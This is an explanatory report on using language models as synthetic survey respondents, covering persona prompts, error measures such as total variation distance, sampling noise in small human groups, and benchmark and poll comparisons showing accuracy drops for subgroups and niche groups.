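# Language models as survey respondents: why accuracy falls for small groups

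## How language models are used as survey respondents, and how their accuracy is measured

A survey finds out what a population thinks by asking a sample of its members the same questions. Interviews are expensive, many people refuse them, and a national survey of ordinary size reaches only a handful of people from any small group. In the early 2020s, researchers began to try using large language models as a cheaper source of answers. These programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question, and records the output as if that person had given it. A collection of such answers is called a *synthetic sample*, or silicon sample.

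Language models are most attractive as survey respondents for groups with few real respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) point out in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that a single wave of one large American survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. A language model can simulate a thousand for the price of the computing time, but their answers may not match those of the real respondents. Models' estimates are often close to the *topline*, the result for everyone in the survey, but less accurate for a *subgroup*, any part of the population that the survey reports separately.

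### From persona to percentage

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much American adults worry about paying their bills. She draws 1,000 profiles from the mix of ages, sexes, races and incomes in a census or an existing survey. Each profile becomes a *persona prompt*, a short text that tells the model to answer as, say, a 34-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree who earns $60,000 a year. The prompt is followed by the question, worded as in the human survey, and the answer options (a lot, a little, not at all). The model picks one, and a script records it. Asking 50 questions of 1,000 profiles, one question at a time, takes 50,000 calls to the model. The script then counts the answers, weights them if the profiles do not match the population, and reports percentages, as a poll would. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes much the same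 procedure in four stages, the last of which is a comparison with human answers that users must skip if they have none.

Researchers make choices within this routine that affect the result. Models tend to choose some answer labels more than others, so Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, shuffle options that have no natural order. They also vary the wording of the instructions. Researchers can have the model play one person at a time, or ask it how 1,000 people of a given description would divide among the options, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos did in their main tests. Another method is to read the probability the model assigns to each option's letter instead of using its text.

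Since calls cost so little, it is tempting to make up for doubtful answers with more of them. This does not work. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, split the expected squared error of a synthetic estimate into two terms:

expected squared error = σ²/M + b²

Here M is the number of generated answers, σ² is their variance, and b is the bias, the difference between the share the model would converge to with unlimited calls and the true human share. Raising M shrinks the first term but does not change b. If 45% of people say yes to a question and the model answers yes 50% of the time, a standard 95% confidence interval from 100 generated answers contains the true share 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it does so 10.9% of the time, because the interval is narrower but still centered near 50%.

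### The first silicon sample

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues, 2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023, gave the method its name. The researchers used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases, which tracked the differences between kinds of people, and that the right description would elicit the matching bias. Most discussion of bias in such systems had treated it as a single overall lean. Argyle and colleagues coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and circumstances in a model mirror those within human subpopulations. Their claim was therefore about subgroups from the start, including combinations such as Black immigrants and female Republicans.

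The proposal had a statistical side as well. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, and a model without a persona inherits their mix. If B stands for a person's background and V for a vote, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

with the sum running over all backgrounds. Internet text supplies a skewed P(B). Argyle and colleagues threw it out and took the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. That left the model to supply only P(V | B), how someone with a given background votes. Everything then rests on that term, since no choice of backgrounds can repair it where the model has it wrong.

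For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys, the researchers wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including race, age, churchgoing, ideology and party, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about whom that person had voted for. The simulated share for the Republican candidate was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the human respondents. In 2016 it was 43.2% against 47.7%, and in 2020 it was 47.2% against 41.2%. The researchers also compared each simulated vote with the real one using the tetrachoric correlation, a correlation measure for yes-or-no variables. It was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years, and more than half of the correlations within subgroups also reached 0.90. The correlations were much lower for pure independents, people who lean towards neither party, at 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02.

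Argyle and colleagues attribute this to pure independents themselves, who care least about politics, know least about it and feel most torn between the candidates. That may well be right, but the study's design suggests another explanation. The backstories stated party and ideology, and Americans who name a party usually vote for it. Pure independents are the only group without that cue. Hou and Wang note more generally that party provides much of the predictive information on political questions, and that a study that supplies it tests something different from one that starts from demographics alone. High agreement among women or white respondents, for example, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model had learned anything about those groups.

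The paper suggested using silicon samples to try out hypotheses before paying for human subjects. Its own first experiment with silicon samples cost $29. The researchers did not expect every simulated person to match the real one.

### Population, group and person

Researchers have tested language models on three separate tasks: estimating a survey's overall results, estimating how a subgroup's answers divide, and predicting what one person will say. They have tested the third least often. Of the 27 empirical reports in Hou and Wang's review, 23 compared the distribution of answers to single questions, 19 compared differences between subgroups, and 6 scored predictions for individuals. Some reports did more than one of these.

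Individuals are the hardest to predict because people with the same profile disagree. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded traits and values of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical human answer for the profile, while the real people's own answers correlated only 0.44 with it. The models' answers correlated just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the real person behind each profile. Roughly 0.44 is the highest correlation any method could reach from these profiles, because they don't explain the rest of the variation in people's answers. *Digital twins*, which simulate one real person using that person's earlier answers or an interview, are an attempt to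 raise this limit by giving the model more information about the person.

Trying to predict individuals' answers can also make the group result less accurate. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes the two. A model that always answers yes is right about 60% of the individuals but predicts a unanimous group. A model that says yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) documents prompts that improved the match to individuals and worsened the match to the distribution. Interpreting a claim that a model is "85% accurate" therefore requires knowing the task and having a baseline for comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) criticizes studies of individuals for usually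 leaving out simple baselines, so readers cannot tell whether the model does better than looking up the most common answer for the person's demographic group.

### Two measures of error

*Mean absolute error* is the average difference between the model's percentages and the human percentages, ignoring whether the model is too high or too low. If 62%, 45% and 30% of people agree with three statements and the model's figures are 58%, 55% and 31%, the differences are 4, 10 and 1 points, and the mean absolute error is 5 points. With the signs kept, the average would be just over 2 points, because the underestimate on the first statement would partly cancel the overestimates on the other two.

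*Total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences across all answer options. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the distributions to match. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a real example from the question about worry over bills. In the whole population, 34% answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12%, 43% and 45%. The differences of 22, 3 and 19 points sum to 44, so the distance is 22 points, meaning that about one in five high earners would have to change their answer for the group to match the whole population.

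The mean absolute error over the same three options is 44/3, or 14.7 points. Mean absolute error divides the summed differences by the number of options, while total variation distance always divides them by two. The two measures are therefore equal on yes-or-no questions and differ more as the number of options grows. With five options, a total variation distance of 20 points is a mean absolute error of 8. Comparing error figures from different studies can mislead if the studies use different measures or numbers of options.

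Correlation measures whether the model's answers rise and fall with the human ones, and it doesn't change if the model's answers are all too high or too low by the same amount. In the first silicon sample, for example, the correlation with real votes rose at each election, from 0.90 to 0.94, while the topline error grew from 1.3 to 6 points.

### What a good topline can hide

The topline error is the average of the signed subgroup errors, weighted by group size. Suppose a model's estimate is 1 point too high for 90% of the population and 15 points too low for the other 10%. The topline is then off by 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 points. Most pollsters would be very happy with that error, but the estimate for the 10% would be useless to anyone who had commissioned the study to learn about that group. The topline can't be used to check accuracy for even smaller groups, because a 25-point error on 2% of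 the population moves it by only half a point.

Errors of equal size in opposite directions can cancel out in the topline. In one of Hou and Wang's examples, two groups each make up half the population, and 30% of one and 70% of the other agree with a statement. The model gives 50% for both, so the topline is exactly right but the 40-point gap between the groups is lost. In another example, the human groups are the same, but the model puts agreement at 40% and 80%, and the synthetic sample is made up of 70% first-group and 30% second-group respondents. This produces a topline of 52% against a true 50%. Correcting the mix raises the topline to 60%, which reveals the error in the answers that the wrong mix had mostly offset.

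*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) scored eleven GPT and Claude models on twenty broad groups and found that a model's error for a subgroup and its error for the full population correlate between 0.68 and 0.89. Much of the time, then, a model that is wrong about a group is wrong about the full population in the same direction, so the full-population error gives some warning of the group error. The error specific to a group can still be large, and it differs between models. On a question about vaccine safety, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* found that six demographic traits explained 28% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and 7% of the variation in GPT-5.4-mini's, and that the two models erred in opposite directions.

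Scoring each subgroup separately only partly solves the problem, because most broad groups are close to the average. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a rule that gives every group the survey's central answer. The rule matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 tests. A model can therefore get a reasonable subgroup score without capturing any differences between groups, so tests should measure those differences as well as the accuracy of each group's answers.

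### Noise in the human benchmark

The human figure in these comparisons is an estimate too. If a true share p of a group holds some view, and a survey reaches n of its members at random, the result will fall within this margin of p in about 95 surveys out of 100:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error is widest when p is one half. It is then about 7 points for 180 people and about 18 points for 30. A model that gave the exact true percentage for both groups would still appear less accurate on the group of 30, because the survey's estimate for that group has more sampling error.

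The 18-point margin for a group that small is the upper end of the error that chance usually produces. The average chance error is only about 40% as large, so subtracting the full 18 points from a measured error would be a mistake. Sampling noise and the model's own error also combine as squares, so the expected squared gap is the squared model error plus p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share answering yes and n is the number of people sampled from the group. The following figures apply both rules to a yes-or-no question with p = 0.5.

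| People in the human group | 95% margin (points) | Average miss of a perfect model (points) | Typical gap for a model truly 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| 180 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 17.9 | 7.3 | 13.5 |

The last column is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps. If a model were equally wrong about a large group and a group of 30, its error would appear about a third larger for the small group. Sampling noise alone is a poor explanation for a reported difference much bigger than that.

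Real surveys are noisier than the formula implies, because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others. In the Pew Research Center panel that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, weighting multiplied the variance by 1.8 to 2.0 on average, which would widen the 18-point margin for 30 people to about 24 or 25 points. Such formulas also leave out other errors, such as the bias that arises when people who never respond hold different views from those who do.

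For total variation distance, the score that a perfect simulator should expect is

½ × √( 2 / (πn) ) × Σ √( pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

with the sum running over the answer options. On a question with four equally popular options this comes to about 15 points for 20 people and 7 for 100. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula by splitting real groups into random halves and comparing the halves. The distances averaged 7.9 points for groups defined by one trait, 12.0 for two traits and 14.7 for three. (These are on the high side. Both halves are noisy and each has half the people, so a perfect model facing the full group should score about half as much.) GPT-4o-mini's errors were 21.2, 23.8 and 26.9. Noise cannot account for errors of that size. The researchers do put the rise from one trait to three down largely to noise, with the caution that distances of this kind do not subtract cleanly.

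Their most striking case is the Republican atheist, a profile with a raw error of 27.7 points. They attribute 9.9 of those points to the small human sample, which leaves 17.8, less than the average for typical profiles. The exact split is unreliable because, by their own account, the subtraction removes too much when the model's error is the larger part. But among groups of at least 100 people, where they needed no correction, the model was no less accurate for rare combinations of traits than for common ones. Ignoring group size would have made the model appear less accurate for rare combinations.

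*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* uses sampling error to express a model's accuracy as the number of real group members one would have to interview to do as well, a measure that buyers of research may find more natural than points. Without any survey results in the prompt, the models matched the accuracy of interviewing between 6 people (GPT-6 Luna) and 27 people (Claude Fable 5.2) per group. Using the survey's overall result for every group matched 15 interviews. For men and women, whose views are mostly close to the average, the overall result matched 179 interviews and the best model matched 34.

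### Broad groups and niche groups

Women, Republicans and people aged 30 to 49 are subgroups, and each contains tens of millions of Americans about whom journalists and academics write constantly. A *niche group* is a small subgroup about which little has been written, such as a minor ethnic community, a rare profession, or the buyers of one kind of industrial pump. Kumagae and Kaneko list reaching hard-to-recruit people among the typical uses of silicon samples, but nearly all the published evidence concerns large, widely discussed subgroups.

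Because small samples are noisy, a tester needs enough human answers from a group to score a model on it, and usually only the groups that ordinary surveys already cover have enough. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that pools 20 datasets, could draw its group tests from only five large surveys, since the other 15 had too few participants to split reliably even by a single trait such as age. Kumagae and Kaneko kept combinations of traits shared by at least 100 respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos went down to 20, which is unusually low, but they still built their groups from seven standard traits: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. Some of these combinations, such as Black Republicans, are rare in survey panels but come up fairly often in American political commentary, so results for them may not carry over to groups such as dental hygienists or Zoroastrians.

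The evidence on less familiar groups is thin and somewhat discouraging. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found only one earlier study of silicon sampling in Singapore, by Tan and colleagues, who scored groups as narrow as Indian Muslims. The simulations did best for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) used American data from the World Values Survey and found that adding a detailed persona brought no clear overall gain in two open-weight models. The distortions that personas did cause disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented subgroups. Small human samples make both findings less certain.

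A model's answers can be checked for consistency even where no human benchmark exists. In a real survey, the answers of Black men and of other men combine to give the answers of men. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, test whether this holds for a model by asking about a group directly, asking about its subgroups, and comparing the direct result with the weighted sum of the subgroup results. If the two differ, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, since one that gave the same answer for every group would pass perfectly.

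## Benchmarks that score whole populations and groups separately

Most tests of silicon samples use one survey and a handful of models, which makes their error figures hard to compare. *SimBench* runs 45 models on the same tests, built from 20 datasets of human answers that cover opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, economic choices and moral dilemmas. Each prompt describes the participants, and the model estimates what percentage of them would choose each option. In one set of 7,167 tests, the participants are everyone in a dataset. In another set of 6,343, they are a group of at least 300 people who share one trait, such as being aged 30 to 49.

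### What a score of 0 or 100 means

The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share.

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance)

A model scores 100 if it reproduces the human distribution exactly and 0 if it is only as accurate as a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share. Suppose 80% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question. The uniform guess of 50% is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 68% is off by 12 points and scores 60. A model that predicts 40% is off by 40 points and scores −33.

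When people split evenly, the uniform guess is exactly right and its distance is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The researchers therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. As a result, the uniform guess scores 0 only on average. On an evenly split question, a model that guesses uniformly scores 100, whatever information it has about the people concerned.

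Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.8. Its average distance from the human answers was 19.1 points. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The best models reached about 60 on American opinion questions, but even they often did worse than the uniform guess on Machiavellianism, belief in conspiracies and how funny people find jokes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

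### Groups against whole populations

The figures below come from *SimBench*. The errors are total variation distances in percentage points.

| Model | Overall score | Error, whole populations | Error, groups | Change in score for groups, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 19.7 | 18.3 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 39.5 | 20.1 | 18.9 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | −3.9 |
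| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.5 | 21.1 | 21.2 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 21.8 | −1.3 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 33.5 | 36.2 | n/a |

The last column compares a model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question, and every model did worse on groups. Groups appear no harder to simulate in the two error columns, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error is even slightly smaller for groups (a ratio of 0.93), but those columns cover different questions. The group tests all come from large opinion surveys, which models handle best, while the population tests also include the jokes and the moral dilemmas.

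The loss is small, however. The uniform guess misses by about 36 percentage points on these tests, so 3 points of score amount to roughly 1 percentage point of extra error. Some of that is sampling error. On a question with four equally popular options, a human group of 300 would add a little under half a percentage point to an error of this size. Because the researchers chose questions on which groups disagreed strongly, they consider the measured loss a likely upper bound. The bound applies only to groups like those they tested, which were large and defined by a single trait, so the loss could be much bigger for niche groups.

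The loss in accuracy depended more on the trait that defined the group than on the model. Averaged over the models, it was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are or how often they practise, 5.0 for party or ideology, 4.8 for religious affiliation, 4.5 for income or social standing, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. This is probably because devout and secular people disagree about far more than men and women do, so a model that ignored gender altogether would lose very little accuracy.

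### Model size, longer reasoning and divided questions

Larger models generally scored higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant models scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. Across model families, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the size by about the same factor. One exception was Google's Gemma 3, which did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion.

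*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) examined whether all populations benefit equally from larger models. The researchers scored 85 small models with the same architecture and training text on World Values Survey answers from groups defined by country and six other traits. The amount of computation used in training explained 85% of the variation in the models' error. They then tested 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Predictions improved faster for populations that are well represented in English web text than for underrepresented ones, for which a model's general ability was also a weaker guide to its accuracy. If that continues, larger models will be more accurate for all populations, but the gap between well-documented and poorly documented groups will widen.

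Longer reasoning barely improved scores on *SimBench*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, its score fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and the drop in its score for groups grew. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini lifted its score from 27.8 to 29.0. Instructions to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. The researchers suspect that deliberation makes the models' answers more rational than the answers people actually give. Results from four 2025 models are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

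Results also depended on how much people agreed. The researchers compared 13 base models, which are trained only to predict text, with their post-trained assistant versions. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally popular. The assistants scored up to 40 points higher than the base models on questions where people largely agreed. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76% to 24% split on a yes-or-no question. The base models did better on questions that were more divided than that.

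The researchers blame post-training for narrowing the range of answers. The scoring also contributes, because a model that spreads its answers almost evenly will be nearly right wherever people split almost evenly. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so the base models' success on divided questions may come more from spreading their answers evenly than from knowledge of people's opinions.

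### Whether the differences fall between the right groups

A model with a small average loss on groups may still fail to reproduce the differences between them. *Population Fidelity* measures this directly, using World Values Survey data from five countries and three survey waves. The researchers divided the respondents into 687 cells by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and compared human and model answers on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral. Including fine-tuned versions and two ways of recording answers, they tested 164 combinations of model version, question and method.

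They gave each combination three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and the human answers for a cell. The distance takes account of the order of the options, so mistaking "very happy" for "not at all happy" costs more than mistaking it for "rather happy".
- *Adaptability* compares the typical distance between two cells in the model's answers with the typical distance in the survey. Half the human variation and double the human variation both score 0.5.
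- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, taken over all pairs of cells. It is high when the cells that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers. Negative correlations count as 0.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The invented example below applies these rules to the share of people in three equal-sized groups who agree with a statement.

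| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 40% | 50% | 60% | | | | |
| Flattened | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.93 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Misplaced | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

All four models get the topline of 50% exactly right, and the first three also have the same average error. Those three differ only in adaptability and structure. The last row shows a weakness in the method. Structure depends on how far apart the groups are, not on which of them agrees more, so a model that swaps the opinions of groups A and C gets almost full marks. The overall score needs to be read alongside the errors for each group.

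In the actual tests, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations. Leaving out Mixtral and the fine-tuned versions, 43 of 52 combinations showed too little variation between cells and nine showed too much. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. Flattening is only part of the problem, because when models do vary their answers by demographic profile, the variation mostly doesn't match the real differences between groups.

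The researchers also recalculated the overall score within each demographic category. A model's scores for its best and worst age bands differed by 0.29 on average, and those for its best and worst employment categories by 0.27. Scores for men and women differed by only 0.05. On happiness, the models' average answer was close to the human average in every category, with median agreement between 0.85 and 0.93. Fine-tuning on survey answers from Mexico moved the models' average closer to the Mexican average but slightly lowered their overall score within Mexico.

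Noise in the human data probably lowers the structure scores. Five countries and three waves give at most fifteen national samples, or about 46 cells per sample. A sample of 1,500 people would leave about 33 in each cell, so some of the differences between cells would be due to chance, and even a perfect model would score well below 1. Noise alone is unlikely to bring the median down to 0.06, however.

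### Predicting persons and predicting distributions

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranks 20 models twice, once on how well they predict individuals and once on how well they predict the distribution of a whole population's answers. The data include a large online personality test and economic games played by people from more than 50 countries. The paper compares general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with "behavioral" models, which other teams fine-tuned on records of human behavior. One of these is Centaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments.

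General-purpose models led the individual ranking, with Claude Opus 5 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. Centaur came 18th. In the distribution ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first, Centaur second and Claude Opus 5 third, while GPT-5.6 Sol came eleventh, down from fourth in the individual ranking. Both rankings are based on the share of other models each model beats, so they don't show how accurate even the top model is.

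In the task closest to a silicon sample, a model receives a person's demographic traits and predicts their answer to one item of the personality test. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 32.4%, compared with 24.7% for Centaur. Huang and colleagues compared the distributions of model and human answers using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move for the two distributions to match. Centaur did better on this measure, with a distance of 0.43 compared with 0.73 for the best general-purpose model. Resampling the human answers gave a distance of 0.26 from chance alone. Centaur lost its advantage when the models also received the person's answers to all the other items. Claude Opus 5 then reached 49.0% accuracy and a distance of 0.34, compared with 36.1% and 0.49 for Centaur.

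The difference is mostly in the spread of the answers. Averaged over nine tasks, the leading general-purpose models reproduced between 53% and 70% of the human standard deviation, while Centaur reproduced 93%. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human mean but had the narrowest spread. A researcher using such a model to study a group would get a decent average but too few unusual answers. The benchmark scores models at the level of the person and the whole population, so it does not directly measure accuracy for particular groups.

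A language model can outrank other language models and still be less accurate than simpler methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared four models with a table of each demographic group's most common answers. On the General Social Survey, an American study, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best model was 0.1 percentage points lower, and a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models trailed the table by 13.9 to 21.8 points when asked for a single answer. The table has the advantage of being built from human answers to the same questions, so researchers don't have one for a new question. The comparison shows that the models add little where a table exists.

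### Comparing group error with population error

If a benchmark reported one error for a whole population and another for its niche groups, readers could divide the niche-group error by the population error. SynthBench's *Methodology* describes a public leaderboard that comes fairly close to this. It compares models' answers with human answers, overall and for each demographic group, using nine survey sources. The main source has 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and covers 56 American groups defined by eleven kinds of trait. Most of these are familiar subgroups with 50 to 500 respondents each, and few if any would count as niche groups.

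Two of the five measures in its combined score concern groups, and both can overstate how well a model does. The first measures how even accuracy is across groups, as 1 minus the ratio of the group scores' standard deviation to their mean. A model that scores 0.6 for every group gets 1, while one that scores 0.95 for half the groups and 0.85 for the rest gets 0.94, even though it is more accurate for every group. The second measures how much closer a persona prompt brings the model to the group it names, but it counts any deterioration as zero. If personas improve results by 2 points for half the groups and worsen them by 2 points for the other half, the measure shows an average gain of 1 point instead of none.

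The leaderboard's treatment of sampling error is more useful. Its maintainers use the agreement between two simulated halves of the human sample as a ceiling for any model's score. The ceiling is 0.9995 for a full survey wave and about 0.95 for small groups, so sampling error alone makes the shortfall from 1 about a hundred times as large for small groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models on Lithuanian workplace-psychology questionnaires, argues that benchmarks without such ceilings and simple statistical baselines consistently overstate how closely models resemble people. On one questionnaire, ten models matched the human pattern no better than shuffled items could, even where their raw similarity scores passed the conventional threshold for an identical structure.

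Unequal sample sizes distort the ratio of group error to population error most when the model is accurate. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, with a population sample of 1,000 and a group sample of 30, a model that is truly 10 points off for both will typically have a ratio of 1.3. A model that is truly 2 points off for both will typically appear 2.5 points off for the population and 9.3 for the group, a ratio of 3.7. The more accurate model has the worse ratio, even though each model is as accurate for the group as it is for the population.

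The same problem affects *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B predict how different groups of people would rate the safety of chatbot conversations. The model's squared error rose with every trait added to a group's description and was generally higher for less common racial groups. The researchers attribute this to sparse evidence about such groups. That is plausible, but each added trait also shrinks the human group, so sampling error could account for some of the rise. Some groups in this dataset are very small. *SimBench* accepted as few as ten raters from it, compared with 300 people in its group tests.

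Differences in the questions can push a ratio either way, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.93 showed. A ratio also hides the size of the errors. A model that misses by 1 point for the population and 5 for a group has a ratio of 5, while one that misses by 10 and 15 has a ratio of 1.5 but is worse on both. Benchmarks should report both errors, for the same questions. To equalize the noise, a tester can repeatedly draw random samples of the group's size from the whole population and score the model's population estimate against them. If the error for the group is still clearly larger than the error for these samples, the model is less accurate for that group on those questions. The comparison still can't distinguish a model that knows little about the group from one that gives everyone the average answer, because both will do worse on a group whose views are far from the average.

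## Tests against American political polls

Benchmarks reuse published surveys, whose results may have appeared in a model's training data. A pollster can reduce that risk by asking people new questions and giving a model the same questions at about the same time. Most tests of this kind concern American politics, where models have an advantage because polls are common and party loyalty makes many answers easy to guess.

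In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton, Dorff and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the traits of people who took part in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked it to rate how warmly each person felt toward various groups. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the human averages, but its individual ratings varied less from person to person than the real respondents' did. Minor changes in the wording of the prompt altered the results, and so did rerunning the same prompt over three months.

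Too little variation in synthetic ratings makes a study look more precise than it is. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. If the standard deviation is 30 for real ratings and 15 for synthetic ones, then 400 synthetic respondents give a standard error of 0.75 points. A real survey would need 1,600 people to reach that.

Many of the regression coefficients from the ChatGPT data were also wrong. A regression coefficient describes how much an answer changes with one trait, such as age, among people who are alike in the other traits in the analysis. Coefficients are another way to measure differences between groups, so a synthetic sample with accurate averages but wrong coefficients has the same fault as one with an accurate topline but wrong subgroup results.

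### Verasight's first test

The longest series of tests comes from Verasight, a company that sells interviews with its own panel of human respondents. Verasight would lose customers if synthetic samples worked well, so its conclusions warrant some caution. But it publishes its prompts, and some of its results favor the models.

For the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) started with 1,500 American adults whom Verasight had polled in June 2025. A persona prompt described each person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Six OpenAI models then answered three questions as that person: whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, which party they wanted to control Congress, and whether they favored limits on local zoning rules.

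The topline error, averaged over the answer options, ranged from 4 points for the best model to 23 for the worst. The best was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even then. Morris also tried the newer o3 and GPT-5, which did worse. A user without human answers for comparison would not have known which model to pick, so the 4 points are a best case. The detailed results below are all for GPT-4o-mini.

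| Group | Answer on Trump | Humans | GPT-4o-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | Disapprove | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| All adults | Approve | 42% | 39% | −3 |
| Black adults | Disapprove | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Other races | Disapprove | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Young adults | Disapprove | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| Ages 30 to 44 | Approve | 37% | 47% | +10 |

The model overstated hostility to Trump among Black adults and young people, and overstated support for him among people aged 30 to 44. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall result stayed within 5 points. Errors for individual respondents also partly cancelled, because the model misclassified about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters and a similar share of his supporters as disapproving.

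Chance is unlikely to explain the model's error for Black adults. A representative sample of 1,500 Americans includes about 180 Black adults. If true disapproval in that group is 70%, the 95% margin of error is just under 7 points, or about 9 with the kind of weighting that Pew's panel needs. The model was off by 15 points, even though every persona stated the person's party and ideology.

The zoning question came from a housing debate that began after the model's training data ended. Among the human respondents, 28% wanted to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, 43% wanted to leave the rules alone and 29% didn't know. Among GPT-4o-mini's 1,500 synthetic respondents, the shares were 59%, 41% and 0%. The model predicted the wrong winning side, and its estimate is still about 20 points too high when undecided humans are excluded, because only 39% of those with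 an opinion wanted to limit the rules.

Morris also tried to improve the model's accuracy by showing it 50 other personas with those people's real answers, but the topline error rose from 4 points to 6.

### Eight points, ten points and thirty

Verasight has reported several figures for the subgroup error in this test. Morris reported an average of 8 points. A month later, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, put it at more than 10 points, even for Trump approval. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, reported an average of 10 points and up to 30 for the smallest subgroups.

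FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a summary by Morris that clears up most of this. The 8-point error is for "core demographic subgroups", and the 30-point error is for Pacific Islanders. The average of 10 probably includes some of the smaller groups, though Verasight does not explain the change. If eight core groups have an average error of 8 points, adding even one group with an error of 30 raises the average to 10.4.

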